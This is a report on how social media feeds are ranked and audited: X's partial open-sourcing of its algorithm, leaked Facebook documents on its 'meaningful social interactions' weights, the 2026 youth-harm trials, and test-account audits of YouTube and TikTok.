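| Weights in the formula | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
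| Trained ranking model | Withheld | Small version only | Training code and small versions |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Artificial examples only |

X told users in January that it had left out the weights "for security reasons". Lazzaroni complained to Engadget that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. The May release let outsiders run the whole process from search to ranking, but only with a miniature Phoenix. Even the August release omits the parameters of the live model, the prompts for the AI that labels posts, and several cut-off values in the safety rules. Some of its published settings also vary between experimental groups, so a given user's feed may use different ones.

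Musk had promised much more. In March 2023, according to Bekavac and Mayer, he said that the feed would change every 24 to 48 hours and that the public code would reflect substantial improvements. DW's *Twitter reveals code showing why tweets pop-up* quotes his promise to publish "literally everything that contributes to showing a tweet" in the coming weeks. Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates to the 2023 code, in July 2023 and September 2025, so Social Media Today slightly overstates the case when it says that X never updated it.

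On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to release the new code within seven days, with further releases every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). The code came three days late. Seven more releases should have followed by mid-August, but X made only two large ones, on 15 May and 13 August.

A more basic weakness is that outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. In July, Musk promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to make this comparison, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) reports that he set August as the date but named no auditors and no procedure. The release of 13 August covered only the For You feed. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023), Messing saw nothing to suggest that the published parts were fake, although he called the release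 "highly redacted". This offers some reassurance, but much less than a comparison with the running system would.

### A code-level audit of the older system

Bekavac and Mayer audited the original repository as it stood after the update of September 2025, when X added labels from Grok to the older design. The repository has roughly 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end, and a complete reading would still miss the settings that X keeps elsewhere. They therefore worked backwards from what users see:

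1. They used X's public statements to list the components worth inspecting.
2. They began with the code that assembles the finished feed and followed its connections to each component.
3. They set aside code that the feed no longer reaches.
4. They traced every signal that a component uses until they found its origin or the trail left the repository.
5. They graded each component and recorded every missing item as a dead end.

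The grades describe how much an outsider can inspect:

| Class | What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its settings | The 48-hour limit on a post's age |
| II | The rule, but not the settings in use | The discount for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III | Only the request to an outside service and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's labels for each post |
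| IV | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts |

Bekavac and Mayer illustrated the grades by tracing how a paying subscriber's reply reaches someone who doesn't follow that subscriber. The age limit is in the code (Class I). A model outside the repository, called Navi, predicts fifteen responses (Class III), and the code shows the formula that combines them but not its weights (Class II). The code then cuts the score by 25% because the user doesn't follow the author, and cuts the remainder by 25% because the post is a reply. This leaves 56.25% of the original score, unless X has changed the default values. A video carousel in the same feed depends on a product whose code is entirely missing (Class IV).

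The audit found 13 dead ends in code that the feed uses. Three were in Class II, six in Class III and four in Class IV. They include both ranking models, the definitions of Grok's labels and the values of 30 ranking weights. The published code sets all these weights to zero, so its formula would give every post the same score. An outsider could see which responses X predicts, but not how each one affects a post's score.

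The reachability check in step 3 also prevented settings from unused code from being mistaken for dead ends. The update left three old pipelines in the repository, and their files refer to 36 settings that no longer exist anywhere in the repository. The feed has stopped using this code. One of the settings controlled a filter against posts from "competitor" accounts, and without the check, a reader might have accused X of still running that filter.

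Bekavac and Mayer single out three mechanisms that the repository reveals but doesn't explain:

- **Political labels.** Grok can label a post as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code states that the label is "used only for metrics tracking", and nothing in the released code uses it for ranking. But the system can record how many posts of each kind it served to an identified user. This recording is off by default, and the code doesn't show whether X has turned it on or what it does with the records.
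- **Paid checkmarks.** The explicit boosts of 2023 had disappeared or fallen out of use by 2025. The ranking model still receives the author's verification status, though, and could have learned to raise or lower scores because of it. (The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly over the checkmark's design, but not over ranking.)
- **Evergreen posts.** X keeps a table of "evergreen" posts, and the 2025 code adds several ways of finding evergreen content for a feed. All of them are off by default, and the criteria for choosing this content are missing.

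These findings concern only the released code, because an audit of this kind cannot show which parts are switched on or how often they act. The code may also have been out of date within months. According to Social Media Today, Musk said that the algorithm had been "purely AI" driven since November 2025, and X published the rewritten system in January. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse that system because they had begun before its release and X's help pages still linked to the old repository. The weights X published in August fill the most important gap they identified, but for a different system. Their other requests remain useful: the prompts and error rates of the AI that labels posts, a list of which code is live, and version dates that match changes to the running feed.

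### Why shorter code can be harder to understand

TweepCred shows what the hand-built features offered a reader. It calculated a raw reputation from who follows whom and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100:

Reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(raw reputation), rounded and kept between 0 and 100

A tenfold rise in raw reputation adds about 12 points, before any penalty for accounts that follow far more people than follow them. Anyone can check this, argue that it favours celebrities or propose another formula. Although the audit could not establish how much weight the ranking model gave to reputation, the published code at least named and defined the quantity.

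A transformer's code has no such line. The same program could run a model that favours comets or one that favours quarrels, because only the learned parameters would differ. Replacing hand-written rules with such a model therefore shortens the code but moves the decisions into the parameters. The fall from 615,000 lines to 10,000 exaggerates the change, since the old repository also covered notifications and the first version of the new one left much out, but the shift towards learned parameters is clear. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that decisions are moving beyond what even the engineers who work on these systems understand.

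Labels produced by language models add to the difficulty. The 2025 code receives Grok's labels for posts, "slop" or "low quality", without defining either term. The names are weak evidence of what the labels mean. In an example from Bekavac and Mayer, a "safety blocklist" in Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, includes the websites of the BBC and the *New York Times*. Publishing Grok's prompts would help, but auditors would also need the stored labels, because X generates each label only once and running Grok again on the same post might produce a different one.

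### Looking inside a ranking model

Researchers can learn which inputs affect a model's scores without understanding every parameter. Bekavac and Mayer propose scoring matched posts twice, changing only the author's verification status. If a post scored 0.073 without a checkmark and 0.088 with one, the checkmark would have raised its score by about 20% for that user. Phoenix suits this test because it scores each post independently of the others, so any difference must come from the change. But the test works only on the live model, or an exact copy, with realistic user histories. Removing the checkmark from the inputs wouldn't rule out favouritism, because a model can learn to favour paying accounts through other traits they share.

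The miniature Phoenix in the May release has only two layers, so it is far easier to analyze than a full-sized model. Researchers could use it to trace how a past like influences a predicted reply, but their findings might not hold for the live model. They also could not learn what X's live model has picked up from real people by studying a model trained on the artificial data in the August release.

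Partial explanations can still be useful. Li and colleagues, for example, found that products' average scores were narrowing a shopping model's recommendations. A similar analysis of Phoenix could examine how much of a post's score reflects the user's own interests and how much reflects what holds almost everyone's attention.

Even if X published every parameter, all its training data and its current experiments, outsiders could not determine from this material how the feed affects people. They could rebuild a user's feed and test what would change it. They could learn that the model predicts this user will spend two minutes on a quarrel, but not whether the user slept badly afterwards, because the model has no information about that. They also could not calculate how users and creators would react to a new weight. To measure such effects, researchers have to give comparable groups of people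 different feeds and then ask them how they are, as experiments with X users have done.

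## What leaked and court-disclosed company documents show

Internal documents can sometimes show why a company chose what its feed rewards and what its staff later learned about the results. Source code can show only what the feed rewards. In 2021, shortly before Facebook renamed itself Meta, former employee Frances Haugen leaked a large collection of the company's memos and research. In the *Wall Street Journal* report *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used them to follow one change to the ranking formula from its announcement in 2018 through more than two years of internal argument. Facebook had presented the change as a way to improve users' well-being, so the case shows what happened when a large platform tried to build that aim into its ranking.

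### Two reasons for one change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the company's product managers a new goal. Until then they had tried to show people relevant content, and now they were to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but the remaining time to be more valuable.

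Another reason, according to the leaked memos and training videos, was that Facebook feared users might eventually stop coming. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had for years been posting less about their own lives. The company's data scientists never fully explained the decline, although they suspected that professionally made video was partly responsible. In one training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then gave a business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

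That employee was relying on retention to keep the company's interests in line with its users' interests. In the two-selves model, retention does this only in extreme cases.

Facebook built the first version of its new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month, according to an internal note of December 2017 described in a CNN report carried by the Texas television station KVIA. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that significant internal and external research had led to MSI, and that the company had tested various versions before launch. She also denied that MSI was a "sea change", saying the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares.

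### Thirty points for a comment

Hagey and Horwitz list the points that Facebook gave to each kind of response:

| Response | Points in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Other accounts of the documents differ slightly. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaks, gives reshares 5 points and comments 15 to 30, while Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives reshares 30. The two reshare figures probably refer to different kinds of reshare, since the *Journal*'s list gives 5 points to a bare reshare and 30 to a significant one.

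Narayanan reconstructs the ranking formula as a weighted sum, much like the one Instagram uses for Explore, with an adjustment for how close the user is to the person who posted:

MSI score = closeness × [W(like) × P(like) + W(comment) × P(comment) + W(reshare) × P(reshare) + …]

The closeness term is the part most clearly aimed at well-being. A model trained only to predict engagement would already learn how much each user likes posts from friends. Narayanan therefore reads the extra term as a deliberate attempt to favour friends and family even when this reduces engagement somewhat in the short term.

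The rest of the formula could easily outweigh it. Here are three posts with invented probabilities, scored with 30 points each for comments and reshares and with closeness left out:

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's new baby | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.83 |
| A health hoax | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.55 |
| A taunt aimed at a rival party | 0.03 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 1.23 |

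The baby post ranks last even though it is by far the most likely to get a like. If closeness doubled the score of a friend's post, the baby post would score 1.66 and rank first, but a hoax that was slightly more likely to be shared would outrank it again.

### What staff found

The change succeeded by the company's own measures. In tests from August 2018, time on the platform had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted, but comments were declining more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. According to one memo, users also benefited because they found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

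Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. Satisfaction and engagement rose together in Meta's later survey work on Reels, but in 2018 they at least partly diverged, and Facebook kept the new metric. The comparison is rough because the surveys may have picked up other changes to the feed and because Facebook had accepted a fall in time spent.

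Company researchers also examined what people were resharing and wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". A team of data scientists concluded that the heavy weight given to reshared material was making angry voices louder. The first finding is a correlation, so it indicates which posts a reward for reshares would tend to favour, but not how much more people saw of them because of the reward.

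In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

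Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months, while Breitbart's fell by 46% and that of Topix, a site known for local forums, fell by 53%. Facebook had warned publishers to expect losses because it wanted to show less of their work. But Peretti also complained about which posts still did well, and Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

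Political parties described the same pressure. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80% and attributed the change to the algorithm. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to suit the feed.

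These are the parties' own estimates, and a party whose messaging has become more hostile has a reason to blame Facebook. Constella Intelligence, an outside digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017. The conflict itself could explain much of that rise, and the period began before Facebook changed its formula.

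### The weight on anger

Facebook gave emoji reactions five points before it introduced MSI. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that in 2017 the company began counting each "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reaction as five likes. One staff member warned at the time that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", and a colleague replied that it was possible, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

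Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that Facebook weighted all five new emojis equally and did not single out anger for profit, contrary to what some readers concluded from the *Washington Post*'s headline. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had much more influence on which posts the feed promoted.

Both points are fair, and they weaken the claim that Facebook set out to spread anger, but the weight could still have been harmful. A feed ranks posts against one another, and some posts draw far more anger than average. Suppose a recipe gets 200 likes, and a political attack gets 100 likes and 50 angry reactions. If a reaction counts the same as a like, the recipe leads by 200 to 150. If it counts five times as much, the attack leads by 350 to 200, no matter how many hearts other posts get.

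Facebook staff proposed cutting the weights on reactions in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* quotes an employee's explanation that "the voice of caution" had won by not trying to distinguish one emotion from another. In 2020 the company cut reactions to one and a half times a like, and by September it had set "angry" to zero, after giving it weight for about three years. After that, according to Nieman Lab (2021), users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

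### Fixes that Facebook made and declined

Other fixes did risk reducing engagement. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting what Facebook called deep reshares, posts that people see through a reshare when they are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The data scientist wrote that harmful posts could spread this way before the company caught them, and that political operatives and publishers had said they now relied more on negativity and sensationalism.

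Data scientists later identified a more specific cause, a part of the formula called downstream MSI. It raised a post in Chloe's feed if the model predicted that people further along the chain would comment on it or share it, so a post could rank highly for her partly because of how strangers were expected to respond. In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020.

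Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI as a way to improve well-being, but by 2020 Zuckerberg was using it as a limit on how far staff could go in reducing harm.

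Facebook also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020, while leaving comments with a high weight. Narayanan suspects that this change backfired. With a reshare weight of 1.5, the hoax's score in the example above drops from 1.55 to 0.41, as staff wanted. But the taunt now ranks first, with a score of 1.09 against 0.80 for the baby post. Cutting the reshare weight therefore favors posts that provoke arguments, though few leaked documents are recent enough to show whether this happened in practice.

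A Facebook project in early 2021 is a clearer example of a trade-off. The company surveyed users about which posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to tell the two apart. Users were more likely to rate posts as bad for the world when those posts had reached more people. The first version of the model suppressed objectionable posts, but people then opened the app less often, so Facebook released a weaker version.

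In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's briefing, the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of News Feed ranking, told the *Journal* that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

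### Who or what exploited the formula?

The feed could have become angrier because the ranking system exploited its objective, because creators exploited the system, or because managers kept an objective they knew was flawed. The MSI documents contain evidence of all three, but the strength of that evidence varies widely.

The adaptation by creators is the best documented effect. Publishers and political parties in several countries told Facebook that they had changed what they posted and explained why. Ordinary live tests are poor at detecting this kind of failure. If a company tries a new formula on 1% of users, a newspaper or a party has no reason to change its posts for so few people. The incentive appears only once everyone has the new feed, so Facebook could have tested MSI carefully before launch, as it says it did, and still missed how publishers and parties would respond.

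There is also good evidence that managers kept parts of the formula after learning that those parts were faulty. Staff had a tested fix for downstream MSI, and Stepanov's memo records Zuckerberg's condition for releasing it more widely. Such documents can show whether the company was unable or unwilling to fix a fault, which outsiders cannot tell by watching a feed. However, the memo is one participant's account of a meeting, and Facebook did apply the fix to civic and health posts and cut several weights. It is more accurate to say that executives corrected the objective slowly, and only where the loss of engagement was acceptable, than that they ignored the problem.

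When Facebook launched the change in 2018, it may simply have been unable to foresee the effects. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told the *Journal* that Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together, but the platform had become too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire.

The documents offer much less support for the idea that the ranking model found a loophole by itself. The model predicted comments and reshares, and people had chosen the weights. If it had learned to exploit errors in its reward, its predictions would have been wrong, and nobody reported that they were. The feed is still a good example of specification gaming in the broader sense, because it met its literal objective and defeated the purpose. Peretti recognised this when he wrote that "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions".

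The tests of downstream MSI also suggest that the ranking caused some of the harm even when creators did not change what they posted. If those tests covered only a small share of users, as live tests usually do, creators had no reason to respond, and the fall in false content must have come from the new ranking. The published accounts do not give the size of that fall.

Narayanan connects these failures to two attitudes he finds in the documents. Facebook's engineers wanted to stay neutral between kinds of content, and they trusted the algorithm to discover what users wanted. They therefore avoided deciding which posts should do well, and even used a survey to define what their model treated as good for the world. He thinks this left them with very few ways to steer the feed.

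The documents contain little about well-being itself. Staff measured misinformation, toxicity, opinions of the feed and engagement, but none of the published memos on MSI includes findings on whether users became happier or less lonely. The evidence is also selective, because Haugen chose what to copy and journalists chose what to quote. Gizmodo, which published some of the ranking documents, described the view they give as "unfiltered, if fragmented". Many of the critical memos came from employees whose job was to look for harm, and a memo from a team that found nothing wrong would have been less likely to reach a newspaper.

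### Facebook's answers

Backstrom did not dispute that people had taken advantage of the formula. He said that this happens with any optimisation, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, wrote, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," and pointed to research that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good reply to anyone who blames the feed for polarisation as a whole, but the company's data scientists had claimed only that the new weights were making things worse on Facebook.

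Nick Clegg, then the company's vice-president for global affairs, had made a more general defence earlier in 2021 in *You and the Algorithm*. He rejects the picture of users as "powerless victims" of manipulative machines. His subtitle, "It Takes Two to Tango", presents the feed as a joint product of people and algorithms. He also concedes to critics that companies should be frank about how their algorithms work and give users more control over them.

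He is right that users influence their feeds, since the probabilities in the formula come from what they and people like them have done. But users do not choose the weights, and they can't steer their feeds well if they do not know how the system counts their actions. The Hill reports that Zuckerberg encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked. Between 2017 and 2020, anyone who followed that advice boosted the post five times as much as a like would have.

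### The trials of 2026

Courts can force companies to hand over documents that haven't been leaked. Thousands of American lawsuits now accuse social media companies of knowingly designing their products to addict children, which the companies deny. Judges and lawyers select a few of these cases to try first because the verdicts help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

The first of these lawsuits to reach a jury was brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who said that a social media addiction that began in childhood had made her mental health worse. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It set damages at $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins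 Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, and the appeals are pending.

No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers in line for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Another trial, with two young plaintiffs, began jury selection in late October. Meta settled with one plaintiff days before then and with the other on 30 October. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap then settled with both, which ended the trial before the lawyers had finished choosing a jury.

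New Mexico brought a separate case over child safety. In March a jury found that Meta knew its platforms were harming children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on them, and ordered the company to pay $375 million in penalties. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment for young people, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, reports that he also ruled Meta a public nuisance. Meta said it would appeal.

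Later that month Meta settled with most of the other states, which ended another trial over teenage addiction. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports a $17 billion settlement with 47 states, while Claims Journal puts the value at up to $18 billion. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers.

The largest award against Meta in 2026 was for deceptive statements rather than addictive design. In October another New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge relied on 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, and found that Facebook had continued to make such promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. The order quotes a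 private email in which Zuckerberg suggested giving people a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it". Such a document is strong evidence of what an executive intended, but not evidence of what happened to users. Meta's lawyers argued that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. Meta has signalled that it will appeal this ruling too.

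### Liability and the ranking algorithm

The ranking algorithm played only a small part in the addiction cases because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Meta and YouTube argued throughout the Los Angeles trial that the evidence strayed into matters the law protects. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore concentrated on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. The verdict covers the design of the products as a whole and does not show how she would have done with the same features and a differently ranked feed.

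New Mexico's attorney general asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems. Judge Biedscheid found that the platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis, but he declined to order changes to the algorithms, citing concerns about Section 230 and the First Amendment. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), which relies on a CNBC report for the ruling, says that he instead required better tools for identifying users under 13 and easier ways to report them.

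A jury in a case like K.G.M.'s also decides only one person's claim, and the people who sue are those who feel harmed. If an app lowered the well-being of one user in 100 by 10 points on some scale and raised everyone else's by 0.2, the average user would gain about 0.1, yet an injured user might have an excellent case. An app that lowered everyone's well-being by 0.2 would do more harm in total, but perhaps none of its users could prove an injury worth suing over. Settlements are even less informative, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial whether or not its product caused the harm.

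## Outside audits with test accounts and donated data

Researchers without access to a company's documents can study a feed by using it and recording what it shows. In an algorithm audit, they give a system chosen inputs and draw conclusions from its outputs. Many audits use test accounts, automated accounts that imitate users. Others use donated data, which real users agree to share. In much of this work, researchers look for rabbit holes, in which a user's earlier responses lead to increasingly narrow or harmful recommendations.

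### How a test-account audit works

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran a typical audit in August 2022. They sent 140 automated users through the same steps:

1. Log in with a clean history and record the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a video.
2. Watch 40 videos on one assigned topic, for up to 30 minutes each, and record the recommendations again.
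3. Try 40 times to get rid of the topic by a single method, such as pressing "Not interested", and record them a third time.

In the third step, a control group only refreshed the homepage. All accounts assigned to a topic ran at the same time and from the same region, so news events and location could not explain differences between them.

Watching videos on a topic led YouTube to recommend more of them on the homepage. The share of alt-right videos rose from 2% to 20%, and the share of videos attacking religion from 11% to 37%. No topic filled more than half of the recommendations, so Liu and colleagues avoid the term "filter bubble". Almost all left-wing recommendations came from channels the accounts had never watched, which means YouTube had inferred an interest in similar channels. Most alt-right recommendations came from channels the accounts had already watched.

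An audit with test accounts is useful only if the platform treats them as ordinary users. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its browsers on machines inside the country and used each test account only once, so that one run could not affect the next. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gave its accounts American residential IP addresses and checked its set-up against bot detectors.

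### Mental-health videos on TikTok

Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) describes an audit of TikTok with 40 accounts registered to 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. Each scrolled through the For You feed for about an hour a day over ten days. The accounts never liked, searched or followed anything. They watched a video twice if its description contained a term from their list, and skipped it otherwise. Amnesty wrote four scripts, and these are the results for the American accounts:

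| Script | Terms that triggered a second viewing | Videos with mental-health terms |
|---|---|---|
| General interests (control) | 480 terms, such as comedy and travel | 2–4% overall for three of the five accounts |
| Mixed interests | The 480 general terms and 150 on mental health | Under 1% overall |
| Mental health | The 150 mental-health terms | 40–55% at the peak |
| Narrowing | The same 150, then only the 64 darkest | 40–55% at the peak, then a decline |

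The mixed accounts rewatched videos with the same mental-health terms as the third group, but they also rewatched comedy and travel videos, and no rabbit hole appeared. Amnesty thinks this is probably because their list had three times as many general terms and TikTok has far more videos that match them. The result therefore depends heavily on how the accounts are scripted. A typical teenager doesn't rewatch every sad video and skip everything else, although one in a very bad week might come close.

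Only 11 of the 20 Kenyan accounts completed the experiment, because TikTok disabled the others. Amnesty considered the sample too small for statistical tests. The accounts also varied widely, with some reaching their first peak after 500 to 600 videos and others only after 1,500 to 2,000.

Reviewers also examined 540 of the videos shown to accounts with the two mental-health scripts. They classed 17% of those shown on the first day as potentially harmful, and 44% of those shown on the tenth. The category was broad, and almost half of the 147 videos in it showed people describing their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Psychologists disagree about whether such videos help or hurt. Five of the 147 mentioned plans for self-harm or suicide, explained methods or encouraged either.

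The narrowing script tested whether the feed would become darker as a user sought out darker material. In the United States, mental-health content declined after the accounts switched to the darkest terms, probably because fewer than 1% of recommendations contained those terms, leaving the accounts almost nothing to rewatch. The decline is weak evidence that the feed doesn't darken in this way, because the script could check only descriptions and hashtags, and some of the most extreme videos had neither. When a researcher scrolled by hand and could respond to music, images and captions, the feed narrowed within about 20 minutes.

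For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher manually scrolled the feeds of three accounts registered to 13-year-olds in France. Within 20 minutes, almost every video concerned mental health. Videos expressing suicidal thoughts reached two of the accounts within 45 minutes and all three in under three hours.

The team then set up 12 automated accounts. Some copied shorter or longer parts of one account's viewing history, watching the same videos for the same length of time, while a baseline group watched only harmless videos. Each account then waited half an hour and collected at least 201 recommendations without responding to them. When rewatched sad videos made up 4.9% of the history, sad videos made up almost 13% of the recommendations. At 7.6% of the history, they made up 16%. Videos about self-harm had a weaker effect on the recommendations.

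The 4.9% figure understates the accounts' interest in sad videos. It is a share of every video in the history, including those the researcher had skipped, so sad videos made up a larger share of those the accounts rewatched. However, the accounts gave TikTok only one kind of signal. Piotr Sapiezynski, who analysed the data, told Northeastern University that they "just watched" the sad videos and had not even given them a like.

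TikTok objected that the method had produced a predetermined outcome, according to Particle.news' *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint Accusing TikTok of Steering Teens Into Self‑Harm*. The objection is strong against any claim about the average teenager but weaker against Amnesty's narrower claim about safeguards. TikTok had said that it prevents concentrated runs of videos on sadness and hopelessness, a safeguard that matters most for the few users who watch such videos repeatedly. Three accounts are enough to show that the safeguard can fail, but too few to estimate how often it does.

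### Separating the feed from the user's choices

Amnesty's comparison groups show that a feed responds to what an account has watched, but not whether it supplies more of that content than the same person would have chosen anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an audit to answer that question for political videos.

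They started with the browsing records of real Americans and chose 125 viewing histories, most of them heavy in far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations by taking the first video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers attributed the difference to the user's preferences:

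Preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users did. The difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of far-right content, and a further test with far-left users gave similar results. The recommendations also did not become more extreme as the accounts watched more of them.

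According to Hosseinmardi and colleagues, earlier audits found that blindly following YouTube's recommendations led to ideologically biased videos. A hypothetical example shows how both this finding and that of the newer design can be true. Suppose half the videos a user chooses are far-right. When accounts follow the recommendations, one with the same history as the user gets 30% far-right videos, and one with a neutral history gets 2%. An ordinary audit compares 30% with 2%, which suggests that the feed promotes far-right videos to people who have watched them. The newer design compares 30% with the user's 50%, which suggests that the feed moderates what this user watches.

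The second comparison is better for deciding whether the feed or the user contributes more, but it doesn't completely isolate the user's preferences. The real people chose videos on YouTube with its recommendations in front of them, so the feed may have influenced the viewing that the formula counts as preference. Someone who always picks the most extreme of 30 suggestions will also watch more extreme videos than an account that picks at random, even though both depend on the same list. The experiment compares relying entirely on the recommender with using it normally, and has no group without a recommender.

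The results apply to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of borderline content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not test the earlier system. They also measured partisanship, so their findings are not evidence about sad videos on TikTok.

A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube adapts when tastes change. Accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, which can be days of viewing. On the homepage, a few remained after 90. A Filipino student with bipolar disorder told Amnesty about a similar delay on TikTok, where his feed stayed sad after his mood had improved.

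### From test accounts to real people

A test-account audit shows what a platform recommends to an account that behaves in a certain way. To find out how many people see the same thing, researchers also need to know how many users behave that way, which the audit doesn't measure. Suppose an app has 10 million teenage users. The finding would apply to 10,000 of them if one in 1,000 behaved like the test account, and to 500,000 if one in 20 did.

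Records of real behaviour can show how common a given viewing history is. In the data used by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, histories dominated by far-right news made up only about 1% of those that included any news. Amnesty has no comparable figure for teenagers who mostly rewatch sad videos. In a poll it commissioned of 1,000 French people aged 13 to 25, more than half said they often saw disturbing content on social networks, but the poll covered all networks and let respondents decide what counted as disturbing.

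Harm is even harder to establish, because a test account has no mood to measure. Amnesty cites the case of Molly Russell, a British girl who died at 14. About 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm, and a coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. Unlike a test account, her records show what a real person saw, but they don't show what share of other users see as much of this content or how it affects them. People who already feel low may also seek out sad videos, so a link between low mood and sad videos doesn't show which came first. Experiments that assign people different feeds can address this.

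### Do the feedback buttons work?

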